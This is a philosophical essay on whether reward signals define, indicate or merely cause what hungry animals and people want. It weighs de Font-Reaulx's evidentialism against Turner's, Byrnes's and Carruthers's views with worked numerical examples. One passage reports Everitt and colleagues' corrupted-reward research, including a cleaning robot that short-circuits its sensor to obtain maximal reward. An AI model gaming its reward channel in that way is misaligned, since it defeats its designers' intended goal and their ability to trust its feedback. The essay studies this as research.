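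The argument also relies on a disputed reading of the neuroscience. Pober takes the finding about addiction from Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who don't think these parts of the brain compute expected reward. In Berridge's terms, the drug raises "wanting" without a matching increase in liking. That seems closer to Pober's conclusion than to Arpaly and Schroeder's. But Matthen doubts that such wanting is desire in the full sense, because an addict who sees nothing good in the drug may be unable to cite the wanting as a reason for taking it.

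### Can a prediction be a desire?

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward but rejected the idea. They argue that a desire, unlike a prediction, is neither true nor false. If I want it to be sunny tomorrow and it rains, I haven't made a mistake.

Pober replies with the example of someone who believes it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also wants it to be. The belief and the desire have the same content, which will turn out true or false, but the person ought to treat them differently. If the morning is grey, they should give up the belief but needn't give up the desire. If they had a machine that controlled the weather, the desire would be a reason to use it. The example draws on Bence Nanay's distinction between what a mental state represents and how its owner uses it. Pober concludes that a desire could have the content of a prediction, as long as we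 don't treat it as we would a belief.

But the reward system revises its predictions to fit the facts, much as we should revise our beliefs. When the Milky Way disappoints Homer, the system lowers its expectation of how rewarding the bar will be. By Pober's own test, that makes the expectation look like a belief. He could answer that the expectation also moves Homer to buy the bar, which a belief alone wouldn't do. The expectation would then both adjust to the world and drive Homer to change it, and philosophers disagree about whether any single state can do both.

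No one appears to have published a direct reply to Pober yet, but *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers's essay on his book *Explaining our Actions* (2025), goes further in the same direction. Carruthers argues that desires can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can. On his view, to want something is to have a representation of it that includes pleasure, and the pleasure represents how good the thing is for the creature in evolutionary terms. Desires also include an automatic urge to act, which isn't correct or incorrect, but he thinks the pleasure is what counts when people weigh their options.

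Carruthers counts the gut's signals to the brain about sugar and fat as unconscious pleasure. If he is right, these signals carry information about a value that exists apart from them, and they can get it wrong. The response to MDG would be an example, since it registers the molecule as good even though MDG gives the body no fuel. This is no longer a constitutive reading, because the brain could treat food as a reward even if the food lacked the value that the reward represents.

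## Could reward be evidence of a value distinct from it?

De Font-Reaulx defends the evidential reading, which he calls evidentialism. It separates the two roles that *r* plays in the textbook model. On this view, people and other animals learn from the reward signal but try to maximise basic value.

### Teaching about value without being the value

De Font-Reaulx reaches this view by rejecting two others. One, which he calls nativism, identifies reward with the signals that stimuli such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm trigger innately. These signals are simple enough to drive learning. But if they are also what people try to maximise, then people pursue science and love only as a means to more of them, and the best possible life is spent pressing a button that produces them.

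The other is the goal-based view, which identifies reward with achieving goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. Juechems and Summerfield hold a version of it. De Font-Reaulx objects that people have to learn such goals, and that this learning needs some standard for which goals are worth acquiring. His objection is close to the circularity that Juechems and Summerfield admit.

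De Font-Reaulx models the alternative on vision. Light from a cup makes a pattern on the retina, which the brain uses to estimate how far away the cup is. Someone reaching for the cup isn't trying to produce a pattern on their retina. On this view, porridge similarly produces a reward signal, the brain uses the signal to estimate how valuable the porridge is, and the person pursues that value.

This argument overlooks the weak constitutive reading. On that reading, a hungry person also has no reason to press the button, but the reward signal isn't treated as evidence of anything. So evidentialism needs more support than the failure of its two rivals. The best place to look for that support is its implications for learning, because someone who treats a signal as evidence can later decide that it was misleading.

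### A hidden value and a noisy signal

In the formal version, a parameter θ determines how much basic value each step brings, given the agent's starting state, its action and the resulting state. The agent never observes θ, but it receives signals whose probabilities depend on θ and uses them to update its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule. As in the reward function, the state can include the body's condition.

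For one food in one bodily state, we can treat θ as a single number and write

*r* = θ + noise

Suppose someone who skipped breakfast tries an unfamiliar brand of porridge. Before the first spoonful, their best guess at its basic value is 0, with a variance of 4, which means they would be surprised by a value outside the range from −4 to 4. The noise averages 0 and has a variance of 1. The porridge produces a signal of 2. If both the prior guess and the noise follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives

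new variance = 1 / (1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8

new estimate = 0.8 × (0/4 + 2/1) = 1.6

The estimate moves most of the way to 2 because the signal is more precise than the prior guess. It doesn't reach 2 because part of a high signal is probably noise.

Now the person reads on the packet that the porridge contains a sweetener, and they know that this sweetener adds 2 to the signal without adding any value. The right equation was therefore *r* = θ + 2 + noise, and they should subtract 2 from the signal before using it:

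corrected estimate = 0.8 × (0/4 + (2 − 2)/1) = 0

The variance is still 0.8. The person has reinterpreted the reward signal they already had, without eating more porridge or receiving a new signal. A learner that only averages its signals can't do this, because averaging doesn't use information about what caused them.

| Learner | Estimate after tasting | Estimate after reading the packet |
|---|---|---|
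| Averages *r* | 2 | 2 |
| Treats *r* as evidence of θ | 1.6 | 0 |

A reward maximiser needn't be as crude as the averaging learner. If tomorrow's porridge will come without the sweetener, anyone who wants a high *r* has a reason to want it less. The two views differ on a second bowl that still contains the sweetener. Because that bowl will probably produce a signal of 2 again, someone who wants the signal should want it as much as before, while someone who wants basic value should want it less.

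In De Font-Reaulx's own example, he wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and then wants it less. Evidentialism predicts this, but a defender of the strong constitutive reading can explain it too. Perhaps reading the label makes him expect less reward later, when his clothes no longer fit.

John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed much the same idea in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), with a more useful example. Someone eats escamoles for the first time and enjoys them. They learn that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted, and lower their estimate of how good escamoles are. Then they hear that the larvae are very healthy and raise the estimate again, with no new reward signal. Finally, they reflect that people are automatically averse to putting insects in their mouths. They would have felt disgust whatever they valued, so they partly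 undo the reduction they made because of it.

The last step is an example of what statisticians call explaining away. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, but weaker evidence once someone learns that a sprinkler was on. Wentworth and Lorell treat explaining away as a prediction of their view, since beliefs about value should show this pattern if people form them from evidence in the usual way.

Testing this with the second bowl of porridge would be hard, because beliefs can change the signal as well as its interpretation. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, cites a study in which expecting a wine to taste good made it taste better. Reading the packet might make the porridge less enjoyable, and then even someone whose goal was the signal would want the porridge less. An experimenter would have to measure the signal separately from how much the person wanted the porridge.

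The mice's switch from sweetener to glucose doesn't settle the question either. It took two days, during which their guts were sending new signals about both drinks. A learner that included those signals in its average would also have switched.

### When ordinary learning is enough

Evidentialism doesn't require a mouse to apply Bayes' rule. De Font-Reaulx shows that temporal-difference learning can still learn the correct long-run basic values with the noisy signal in place of *r*. The main condition is that the signal is unbiased, meaning that its average for each step equals that step's basic value. The result also assumes that the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state and meets the usual conditions for this kind of learning, such as visiting each state often enough.

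If a bowl of porridge has a basic value of 1 and the signal is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the errors cancel and the learned value approaches 1.

Learning fails when the signal is misleading in a systematic way. De Font-Reaulx's example is a creature for which basic value lies in healthy eating but whose signal tracks sugar. We can give it two foods:

| Food | Basic value | Average signal | Value the learner settles on |
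|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fizzy drink | −1 | 3 | 3 |

The creature will choose the fizzy drink. More experience won't help, because it only brings the estimates closer to the wrong numbers.

The convergence result shows that evidentialism is compatible with the standard account of how animals learn, but it doesn't favour evidentialism over the other readings. Long-run reward equals long-run basic value when the signal is unbiased, but when it is biased the two differ and the learner's estimates follow reward. An evidentialist has to say that the creature with the fizzy drink is failing by its own standard, but on the strong constitutive reading it is succeeding, and nothing it does suggests otherwise. So evidence for evidentialism has to come from creatures that can correct for a bias.

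### What if the eater doesn't know about the bias?

The porridge eater could correct for the sweetener because they had read about it on the packet. Suppose there is no packet, the eater assumes the signal is unbiased, and the signals from *n* bowls average 2. The estimate of θ is then 2*n*/(*n* + 0.25), which is 1.6 after one bowl, 1.95 after ten and 1.995 after a hundred. For an experienced eater, the estimate is almost equal to the average reward, so it's reasonable to ask what the hidden value adds.

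De Font-Reaulx's answer to whether his account is still reinforcement learning suggests a reply. He treats the textbook model as a special case of his own, so we should expect the two to agree in that case. They would still differ in what the eater is disposed to do on finding a packet. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it makes evidentialism a claim about a capacity that some animals may never use and others may lack.

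The problem is worse if the eater suspects a bias but doesn't know its size. Suppose *r* = θ + *b* + noise, where *b* is the bias, and the eater's prior for *b* also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. After enough bowls, the eater knows that θ + *b* is 2. But the eater can't tell from the signals how much of the 2 comes from each, so the estimate of θ stays at 1, with a variance of 2, no matter how much more porridge the eater eats. If the prior variance for the bias were 1 instead, the same bowls would lead to an estimate of 1.6.

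Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a general result of this kind for artificial agents. Their model is one of two that de Font-Reaulx compares with his own. They distinguish the true reward from the reward the agent observes. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

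The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and suppose an agent observes 0.9 for porridge and 0.1 for mud. These observations are correct in one world, but in the other the true reward is 0.1 for porridge and 0.9 for mud, and the channel reports 1 minus the true reward. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and whatever true reward it gains in one it misses in the other. If any true reward could occur with any distortion, every strategy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst strategy.

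So a learner needs some assumption about how its signals can go wrong. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that know their signals are reliable in certain situations and corrupt in only a limited number of others. They show that even then, a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for the corruption can do almost as badly as possible. Richer data help more than these assumptions, because agents that learn about a situation from sources outside it can sometimes overcome a faulty sensor completely.

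An animal has more than one sensor for food. If its taste signals average 2 and it also has an unbiased gut signal that averages 0, then θ is 0 and the bias in taste is 2. Tan's mice may have been in roughly this position with sweetener and glucose. But the gut signal can also be wrong, since the unusable sugar MDG triggers it. The comparison also works only if the animal already trusts the gut signal more than taste.

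### Whose value is hidden?

The other model de Font-Reaulx cites is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in a 2016 paper of the same name. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a game between a person and a robot in which only the person knows the details of the reward function, and the robot has to learn those details as the two interact. In the larger games that Malik's group solved, the person acted in ways that taught the robot what they wanted, and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching.

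In both models the hidden reward comes from someone, either the person in the game or the cleaning robot's designers. A hungry animal has neither, so it's much less clear what its θ could be.

De Font-Reaulx denies that his account requires objective values that exist in the world for the brain to detect. He says basic value is a quantity defined by its role in the mind, which is to regulate a creature's motivation in proportion to the quantity's size. He gives the example of Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We can explain everything about Kurt's psychology in terms of his pursuit of holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. Whether anything makes Kurt's estimates of holiness accurate is a separate question.

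I think Kurt shows that a mind can be organised around estimating something that doesn't exist. But evidentialism also holds that reward signals *are* evidence. If a warm feeling in church raises Kurt's estimate of how holy the church is, he treats the feeling as evidence, but there is no holiness for it to be evidence of. The convergence result also requires a true value, because it concerns a learner whose estimates approach the true θ, and for Kurt there isn't one. The definition is also awkward, because Kurt's motivation is regulated by his estimate of holiness, which certainly exists, rather than by holiness itself.

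In his Michigan dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx develops the idea into a general theory he calls externalism. On this theory, a rational agent represents an option's value, like its weight, as existing independently of the agent, and estimates it from evidence. This again describes how the agent represents value, and leaves open whether the representation is ever correct.

De Font-Reaulx concludes that every motivational state has the same aim, which is to track expected basic value. If so, basic value isn't a goal specific to hunger in the way food might be. Eating is still a target state of hunger, but hunger succeeds or fails by the same standard as thirst and curiosity.

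#### A pattern in the rewards

Wentworth and Lorell give a different answer in a second essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They imagine a television showing a strange computer-generated object. No such object exists, but viewers can still learn about it. For example, they can notice a scratch they had missed and predict that it will still be there later. The object is "a thing" to the extent that treating the images as views of one object makes them easier to summarise and predict. They think a person's values are a thing in the same sense, with reward signals in place of the images.

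This gives them a way to tell a false signal from a true one. If half the screen turns blue, the viewer concludes that the television is faulty, because televisions break that way. Likewise, someone who feels a drug rush can conclude that the drug is interfering with their reward signals. The hidden value is therefore more than an average of the signals, since the best summary may leave out some of them as faulty.

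One commenter objected that this still equates value with reward. Salt can be unpleasant to a rat and then become rewarding when the rat is short of it. The commenter preferred to say that the rat had valued bodily balance all along. The reply was that this description is right if a single standing value summarises the rewards better than a change of values does. The same test would apply to how rewarding porridge is before and after lunch.

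Byrnes, also in the comments, doubted the treatment of drugs. Some people who take a drug say it's awesome and they want more. In his view, whether someone regards the rush as a false signal depends on whether they like the thought of themselves pursuing the drug, so regarding it that way doesn't show that they have detected their true values. Someone who loves diet cola could likewise deny that its sweetness misleads them about anything.

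Another commenter asked what someone would do if they lost all their reward signals and could program new ones. That person would presumably try to restore roughly the old ones, which suggests that their values had survived. The reply compared this to restoring a wiped database from a temporary copy, which is possible even though the database is normally the source of the information, just as values in a normal brain "ground out in the reward stream".

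That last claim brings back a constitutive view, applied to the whole pattern of rewards. A town's climate is the long-run pattern of its weather, and one hot day is evidence about that climate. If values are related to rewards in this way, one reward signal can be evidence of a value that the signals as a whole constitute, so both readings can be true. De Font-Reaulx instead posits a basic value that is distinct from the signals and never changes, whereas Wentworth and Lorell allow that ageing or pregnancy can change a person's values by changing their rewards.

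### Pleasure as a measure of adaptive value

Carruthers is more definite about what the signals indicate. In his book *Human Motives* (2024), and again in 2025, he holds that pleasure represents goodness, understood as adaptive value, which is roughly how much something contributes to survival and reproduction. Displeasure represents the opposite. One of his examples is eating when hungry, whose adaptive value natural selection has fixed innately, though later learning can modify it. For instance, someone who eats a chicken salad and then spends the night vomiting can find chicken disgusting for weeks.

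His fullest argument is in *On Valence*, where "valence" means the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling. Carruthers reasons that:

1. The brain produces pleasure in response to things that are adaptively valuable, or that tend to predict such things.
2. So pleasure carries information about adaptive value.
3. Pleasure guides choice and learning in the way it does because it carries this information.
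4. On the leading theories of representation, a state represents whatever information explains its role in this way.
5. So pleasure represents adaptive value.

The main alternative he considers is imperativism, which treats pleasure as a command for more of the experience itself. If pleasure also drives all our decisions, as some people think, we would always be acting to get certain experiences. For hunger, this would come close to the strong constitutive reading.

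Carruthers makes two points against it that don't depend on the argument above. First, people stare at gruesome accidents, although a command for less of the experience should make them look away. Second, one would expect to find a command in the brain networks that plan actions, but pleasure seems to depend mainly on separate networks. The first point shows only that something else can hold a person's attention despite the command. The second relies on a simplified map of the brain, as he acknowledges.

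Adaptive value makes the pleasure of eating accurate or inaccurate, but it doesn't follow that hungry people want adaptive value. Carruthers says that pleasure doesn't represent adaptive value "as such", and someone eating porridge simply experiences it as good to some degree. A person could learn that a food had no adaptive value and not care.

Whether pleasure accurately indicates value also depends on whether the standard is the ancestral environment or the present one. A third slice of cake would have been good for an ancestor who might not eat the next day, but is probably bad for someone with a full fridge. Premise 3 seems to favour the ancestral standard, since it explains pleasure's role by the information that pleasure has carried in the past.

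De Font-Reaulx wouldn't accept this as a version of his view. He argues in a chapter of his dissertation that identifying pleasant experience with reward signals is empirically implausible. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Carruthers counts certain gut signals as unconscious pleasure, and an evidentialist would also call those signals reward.

### Does hunger represent a need?

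The philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed that the drive itself is an indicator. According to Matthen, Stampe (1988) treats thirst as a mental representation of the body's need for water, and this representation causes the person to drink. Hunger would represent a need for food in the same way. Stampe's indicator comes before the meal and makes the person eat, while de Font-Reaulx's comes with the meal and changes what the person will want next time.

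The first of Matthen's three objections is that hunger often occurs without a need. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when food smells delicious, on festive occasions, and when they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they ate less than usual at the last meal. The second objection is to Stampe's view that the representation is a sensation, a conscious awareness of need. Matthen thinks hunger isn't a sensation, since sensations belong to parts of the body and ordinary mealtime hunger can come without pangs.

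The third objection is that awareness of a need wouldn't be enough to make anyone eat. A fuel gauge near empty leads a driver to refuel only if the driver wants to keep driving. If hunger were like a fuel gauge, a hungry animal would need a further desire to correct the shortage. But Matthen's dog eats when it is hungry without knowing that food will restore its energy or do it any good.

Stampe might answer the first objection by saying that an indicator can be wrong. A smoke alarm that goes off because of burnt toast is still there to indicate fire. But for Matthen, hunger at noon usually isn't a mistake, since an animal often does best to eat before it runs short. Hunger follows a strategy that depends on many circumstances, and he argues that these circumstances have no single fact in common.

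But they have in common that each is a good time to eat. Matthen himself says that the one function of appetite is to determine when it is right to eat, and he describes people with eating disorders as feeling hungry or full at the wrong times, measured against the best strategy. So hunger can be right or wrong about something, even if that isn't a present need.

An indicator of value also avoids the third objection. On de Font-Reaulx's account, estimates of value, unlike estimates of weight or distance, govern behaviour directly, without a further desire. Stampe may be able to say the same. McCormack (2023) counts Stampe's earlier paper (1987) among the "perceptualist" theories, which hold that wanting to do something represents doing it as good in some respect, much as perception represents how things are. If Stampe said that hunger represents eating now as good, he would avoid the first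 and third objections, and he could avoid the second by dropping the claim that hunger is a sensation.

### Does an innate rule bring constitution back?

To use a signal as evidence, a learner needs a rule for interpreting it, such as *r* = θ + noise. It can't discover the rule by comparing its signals with θ, because it never observes θ. At least part of the rule must therefore be innate. A critic can then say that a brain with an innate rule for turning sweetness into value fits the weak constitutive reading, in which sweet food is the brain's goal because the brain is set up to count it as good.

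One possible reply compares reward with vision. The brain may also need innate assumptions to infer distance from a pattern on the retina, but those assumptions don't determine how far away the cup is. Someone who doubts their eyes can measure the distance with a tape. The reply works only if basic value also has a standard that could show the innate rule to be wrong.

De Font-Reaulx's dissertation suggests a value distinct from reward. He thinks evolution has plausibly tuned our minds to interpret reward signals so that they steer us towards what is good for us, "in a normatively substantive sense". If some things really are good for a creature, however its brain evaluates them, then the innate rule can be mistaken and we don't have to return to the constitution view. But Kurt was supposed to make this kind of commitment unnecessary. Without it, as in Kurt's case, nothing outside the rule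 makes a high estimate for sweetener any worse than a low one. De Font-Reaulx can define basic value by its role in the mind or appeal to what is really good for the creature, but only the second gives him an answer to the critic.

Adaptive value might require fewer assumptions as a standard, since whether a food helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce is an ordinary fact about the past. We would still have to show that it is the eater's standard as well as the biologist's. In the worked example, I stipulated that the sweetener added 2 to the signal and nothing to the value, and the eater who read the packet agreed. But someone trying to lose weight could read the same packet and conclude that the porridge was better than they had thought.

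## Does reward only cause goals, without defining or indicating them?

On the causal reading, reward signals help cause what a hungry person wants without defining or indicating it. In roughly the same way, a teacher's praise can help turn a child who practises scales into an adult who loves Schubert, though the adult isn't playing for praise and the praise never measured how good Schubert is.

### Turner's slice of pizza

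Turner makes the best-known argument for this reading in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay is about artificial agents, but its main example is a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, perhaps including the thought that the pizza shop is nearby and the impulse to lift a slice when hungry. Few of these thoughts were about reward, because the person was mostly thinking about pizza. So the person ends up with stronger pizza-seeking thoughts and no new interest in reward. If they had been thinking about how the pizza would activate their reward circuits, the brain would have strengthened that thought, and they could gradually come to care about reward itself. Turner accepts that this can happen but expects it to be less common.

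Turner also imagines an agent that earns reward for putting away rubbish in a blue room. Nobody expects it to start seeking blue walls, although they were present at every success. Reward was too, and Turner asks why we should treat it differently. One answer is that walls change colour from room to room, while reward is present whenever this kind of strengthening occurs. Turner concedes something similar when he says that a wide variety of tasks might all strengthen thoughts about reward. Human lives include a wide variety of tasks, but most people have never had a thought about their reward signals that those tasks could strengthen.

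The learning methods Turner had in mind, called policy-gradient methods, can change behaviour without storing any estimate of reward. Suppose a hungry person reaches a corner with a bakery to the left and a park to the right. The learner keeps a preference number for each turn, both starting at 0, and the probability *p* of turning left depends on the difference between them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(left − right))

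After a left turn that brings reward *r*, the left preference rises by *r*(1 − *p*) and the right preference falls by the same amount. (A learning rate of 1 keeps the sums simple.) If the person turns left three times and *r* is 1 each time, the numbers are:

| Visit | *p* before | Change in each preference | *p* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.87 |

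The learner now usually turns left when hungry, but it has no estimate of how much reward the bakery brings. The mouse that heard a tone before its cheese did have an estimate of the reward to come, *V*(tone).

This difference matters because Turner later restricted his claim. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it, and said only that it makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. He had also written that reward is "not an optimization target at all", but now says only that it doesn't automatically describe what an agent values. He now thinks some artificial agents are more likely to seek reward than he believed in 2022, because language models already have the concept of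 reward before reinforcement learning begins. People don't start with that concept, and he still thinks they come to value their friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

Brains probably fall partly outside the restricted claim. If dopamine carries a prediction error, the brain must predict reward. People also plan, imagining several outcomes and choosing the one that seems best. Critics of the essay argue that a planner that chooses by predicted reward is aiming at reward. Turner expects to reach conclusions about many planners similar to those in the essay, but he thinks the answer may depend on how much of an agent's decision comes from searching through possible outcomes.

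Some of the disagreement is about what the word "reward" means. Turner complains that a neuroscience review describes animals as learning to choose actions "to obtain rewards". A commenter replied that "rewards" there means things like cheese and water, with numbers representing how good they are. In that sense a hungry mouse does seek reward, and Turner has no reason to deny it.

Turner also mentions a case that counts against his view. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry and needed the calories. If he's right, people who don't badly need food are partly after an experience, while very hungry people are after food. But the choice is about pleasure, and Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's prediction errors.

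### Byrnes's slot and his two systems

Byrnes defines a reward function as whatever function occupies the reward slot in a learning algorithm. This definition leaves open how the function relates to what the trained agent wants. That is a question for computer science, and the answer varies with the algorithm. Given unlimited time in a finite, fully explored environment, most algorithms will produce an agent whose actions maximise reward. Under other conditions, the agent may not care about its reward function or even be aware of it. No one has tried every food in every bodily state, so we can't infer what hungry people want from this mathematical guarantee.

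In the brain, Byrnes assigns most of the innate work to what he calls the Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, acquires its contents over a lifetime. He presents this as his own model and not as the consensus of neuroscientists. Roughly, a hungry person comes to want a particular lunch as follows:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as going out for a burger.
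2. Learned predictors forecast what will follow from the thought, for example a certain taste.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines these forecasts with its own information about hunger and pain, and rates the thought as good or bad.
4. A good thought persists and can control the muscles, while a bad one gives way to another thought.
5. The outcome then trains the predictors.

Learning from reward turns the drive into an explicit desire for the burger, and planning turns the desire into a walk to the bus stop. Byrnes describes the Steering Subsystem as a fairly simple input-output machine that doesn't understand the world and has no explicit goals, so on this model it would be a mistake to ask what it wants. The Learning Subsystem isn't a separate agent either, because it can't sustain a thought that the Steering Subsystem rates as bad.

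Byrnes applies the model to a hunger striker. He thinks the striker's wish for freedom comes ultimately from innate social drives rather than from reason, just as their hunger comes from an innate drive. He argues that a learner whose reward was always zero would act at random forever and would never take up a cause.

Byrnes's view therefore differs from Turner's. A policy-gradient learner could keep turning left at the corner after its reward signal stopped working, provided it also stopped learning. In Byrnes's model, however, the Steering Subsystem rates every thought as it occurs. Reward helped cause the desire for a burger, but the innate system also influences whether a person acts on that desire now.

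#### Refusing the drug

Byrnes's main evidence that learned wants can depart from reward is that some people refuse addictive drugs. In *Reward Function Design* he adds that some people alter the reward itself. Someone with an alcohol problem may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks their effects. Byrnes describes these people as in effect editing their reward function to agree with their value function. In his account, wants can depart from reward because the brain uses its learned value function to judge a plan before acting, and reward can correct that judgement only afterwards, so a person who never takes the drug never gets the correction.

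But a value function estimates long-run reward, and a drug that is rewarding tonight may bring little reward overall. Suppose a dose brings a reward of 10 now and −2 at every later step, with a discount factor of 0.9. The later steps add up to −2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or −18, so the total is −8. An agent that cared only about reward would also refuse the drug, and if it expected its resolve to weaken later, it would have a reason to take naltrexone. So the example shows learned value overruling *immediate* reward. To show that people want something other than reward, Byrnes would need an example of someone who refuses a drug even though it would bring them more reward over their whole lifetime.

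### Byrnes and de Font-Reaulx compare definitions

In the comments under *Reward Function Design*, de Font-Reaulx raised the distinction between constitutive and evidential interpretations of a reward function. Byrnes replied that his own definition, the slot definition, was neither. He added that people's feelings about their innate drives don't fit either label well.

De Font-Reaulx agreed with most of this but thought it missed his point. He said a reward function provides both the success metric and evidence of whether the agent has succeeded by that metric, and that these two roles could in principle be separated. On a constitutive interpretation, the signal is itself the metric, so the roles cannot be separated. He thought that whether a trained agent is aware of its reward function was mostly a different issue.

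Byrnes said he was very confused. In his field, "success" means that an AI is trying to do what its programmer wanted. He asked whether the AI or the human was supposed to interpret the reward function, and why a human's interpretation should matter when the code would run the same way regardless. He also asked whether de Font-Reaulx meant that some algorithms have constitutive reward functions and others have evidential ones and, if so, whether he could name one of each.

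De Font-Reaulx conceded that "interpretation" was probably a poor choice of word. He had meant success from the agent's own perspective, which is the quantity the agent maximises in expectation. He agreed that his distinction makes sense only if algorithms really do differ in whether they treat reward as constituting success or as evidence of it. He classed standard temporal-difference learning as constitutive, because the observed *r* is both the signal and the thing whose long-run total the agent estimates. An evidential algorithm would maximise a hidden quantity and treat *r* as a noisy observation of it. He didn't know of a well-known algorithm that fitted this description well, but he thought some Bayesian methods could be adapted to it, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning uses similar ideas.

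The exchange moved the dispute from how to describe a learner to how the learner works, which seems like progress. De Font-Reaulx had just classified temporal-difference learning, the leading model of how animals learn from food, as constitutive. His own convergence result makes that classification less clear, because the same update rule can learn the value of a hidden quantity if the signal is unbiased. A constitutive learner and an evidential one could therefore run the same two lines of arithmetic, and Byrnes could fairly ask what in the code separates them. The difference would have to be some further machinery, such as a stored assumption about noise or a way of discounting a signal once the learner knows its source. If a mouse has no such machinery, de Font-Reaulx's classification seems to imply that reward constitutes the goal of its hunger.

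### Does learning need a success metric?

De Font-Reaulx agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such. But he thinks Turner goes too far in treating reward only as something that shapes dispositions. In his terms, reward is a success metric but not a target state, and he gives two arguments for this view.

One argument concerns animals that keep learning while they act, and so have to decide when to exploit what they know and when to explore. Suppose lunch at someone's usual café is worth 5, and a new café is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0. With one lunch left before they move away, the usual café is better, because the new one is worth only 4 on average. With two lunches left, going to the usual café both times is worth 10. Trying the new café first is worth 4 on average, but the person can then choose the better café for the second lunch, which is worth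 8 or 5 with equal chance, or 6.5 on average. The total is 10.5, so exploring is better. To make this comparison, the person has to put the food and the information on one scale. De Font-Reaulx says that an account on which reward merely pushes the agent towards certain states has no such scale.

A defender of the causal reading could reply that animals may explore without comparing anything. A person with an innate habit of trying something new one day in ten would also find good cafés, as would Singh's simulated bird, which earned reward for doing what it hadn't done lately. But a person with that habit would be just as likely to try a new café on their last day in town. If people explore less when they have few meals left, as seems likely, the habit can't fully explain their behavior, and something in them is weighing future benefits.

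The other argument is that brains seem to compare options in a common currency. Someone choosing between porridge and a nap apparently has to measure both in the same units. De Font-Reaulx describes the common-currency view as dominant in the neuroscience of motivation. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, defends it in *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026). He says that impressive support for the view has built up over three decades, but that critics have raised serious concerns, including that some pathways to action bypass value and that dissimilar psychological systems don't share a currency.

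Much of the evidence for a common currency is that the activity of many neurons varies with how much an animal values an option in a particular task. Hayden and Niv are sceptical, and consider the alternative that the brain doesn't represent value on a common scale. The learner at the street corner suggests how this could work, since it chose between the bakery and the park without estimating what either was worth. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* denies that there is a universal scale, and proposes that people compare options only by narrower "covering values", which may depend on their goals or current state. A hungry person might then compare porridge with toast by how filling each one is, but couldn't use that scale to compare either with a phone call to a friend.

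Even if both arguments succeed, they show only that an animal has a success metric, not that the metric is reward. De Font-Reaulx regards reward signals as evidence of the metric, not strictly as the metric itself. A supporter of the strong constitutive reading could accept both arguments and say that the metric is the signal. So the arguments count against a purely causal reading but don't help much in choosing between the alternatives.

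### Goals that define reward

In Turner's account, reward causes goals. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that goals determine what is rewarding. They define a goal as a representation of a future state that an agent is motivated to realise, and reward as a signal that measures the agent's performance against its current goal. Two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing, will find different outcomes rewarding because their goals differ.

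Their opening example comes from Roald Dahl's *Matilda*, in which a boy enjoys a stolen piece of chocolate cake and the headmistress then makes him eat a whole one in front of the school. He soon feels sick, but when the other children start cheering, he finishes it with new energy. The cake is much the same throughout. On the goal-based view, the boy's goal has changed by the end to finishing the cake, which has nothing to do with hunger.

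Experiments support part of this. People can treat a new, otherwise neutral outcome as a success as soon as it fits their current goal, and learn from it as they would from a reward. In another study, people choosing among more valuable items decided faster when asked to pick the best, but more slowly when asked to pick the worst. If the brain simply registered how rewarding each item was, the instruction shouldn't have reversed the effect.

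Hunger fits the definition less easily. Molinaro and Collins note that a juicy burger may not appeal to someone who has just had a big meal. They explain this with the homeostatic model of reward, and they count the model's set point as a goal. But their definition requires a goal to be a *representation of a future state*, and it's far from clear that a set point for energy is one. They list the difference between explicit and homeostatic goals among their open questions.

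#### The regress

If goals determine reward, something has to determine the goals. Molinaro and Collins propose that people choose goals by their value and learn that value partly from the rewards of earlier goals. Someone might decide to become a doctor because of the salary and the comforts it would buy. Molinaro and Collins admit that this makes the theory circular, but they think goals and rewards may actually determine each other in this way. Success at a goal makes a person more likely to choose it again, which could explain how interests deepen and how addiction develops.

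De Font-Reaulx argues that the goal-based view leads to this regress because learning a goal already requires some standard of success. He also objects that goals such as proving Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers play a very different role from simple reinforcers such as calories, so a theory shouldn't treat both as rewards.

Circular dependence between goals and rewards needn't be vicious if it unfolds over time. This year's goals can depend on last year's rewards, which depended on the goals of the year before, and so on back to infancy. The chain has to start with something unlearned, and a newborn's hunger is an obvious candidate. Molinaro and Collins seem to allow for this when they tie the value of some goals to innate bodily set points. But then the theory uses drives like hunger to explain acquired goals, and hunger's own goal needs a separate explanation.

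#### Attachment to reward objects

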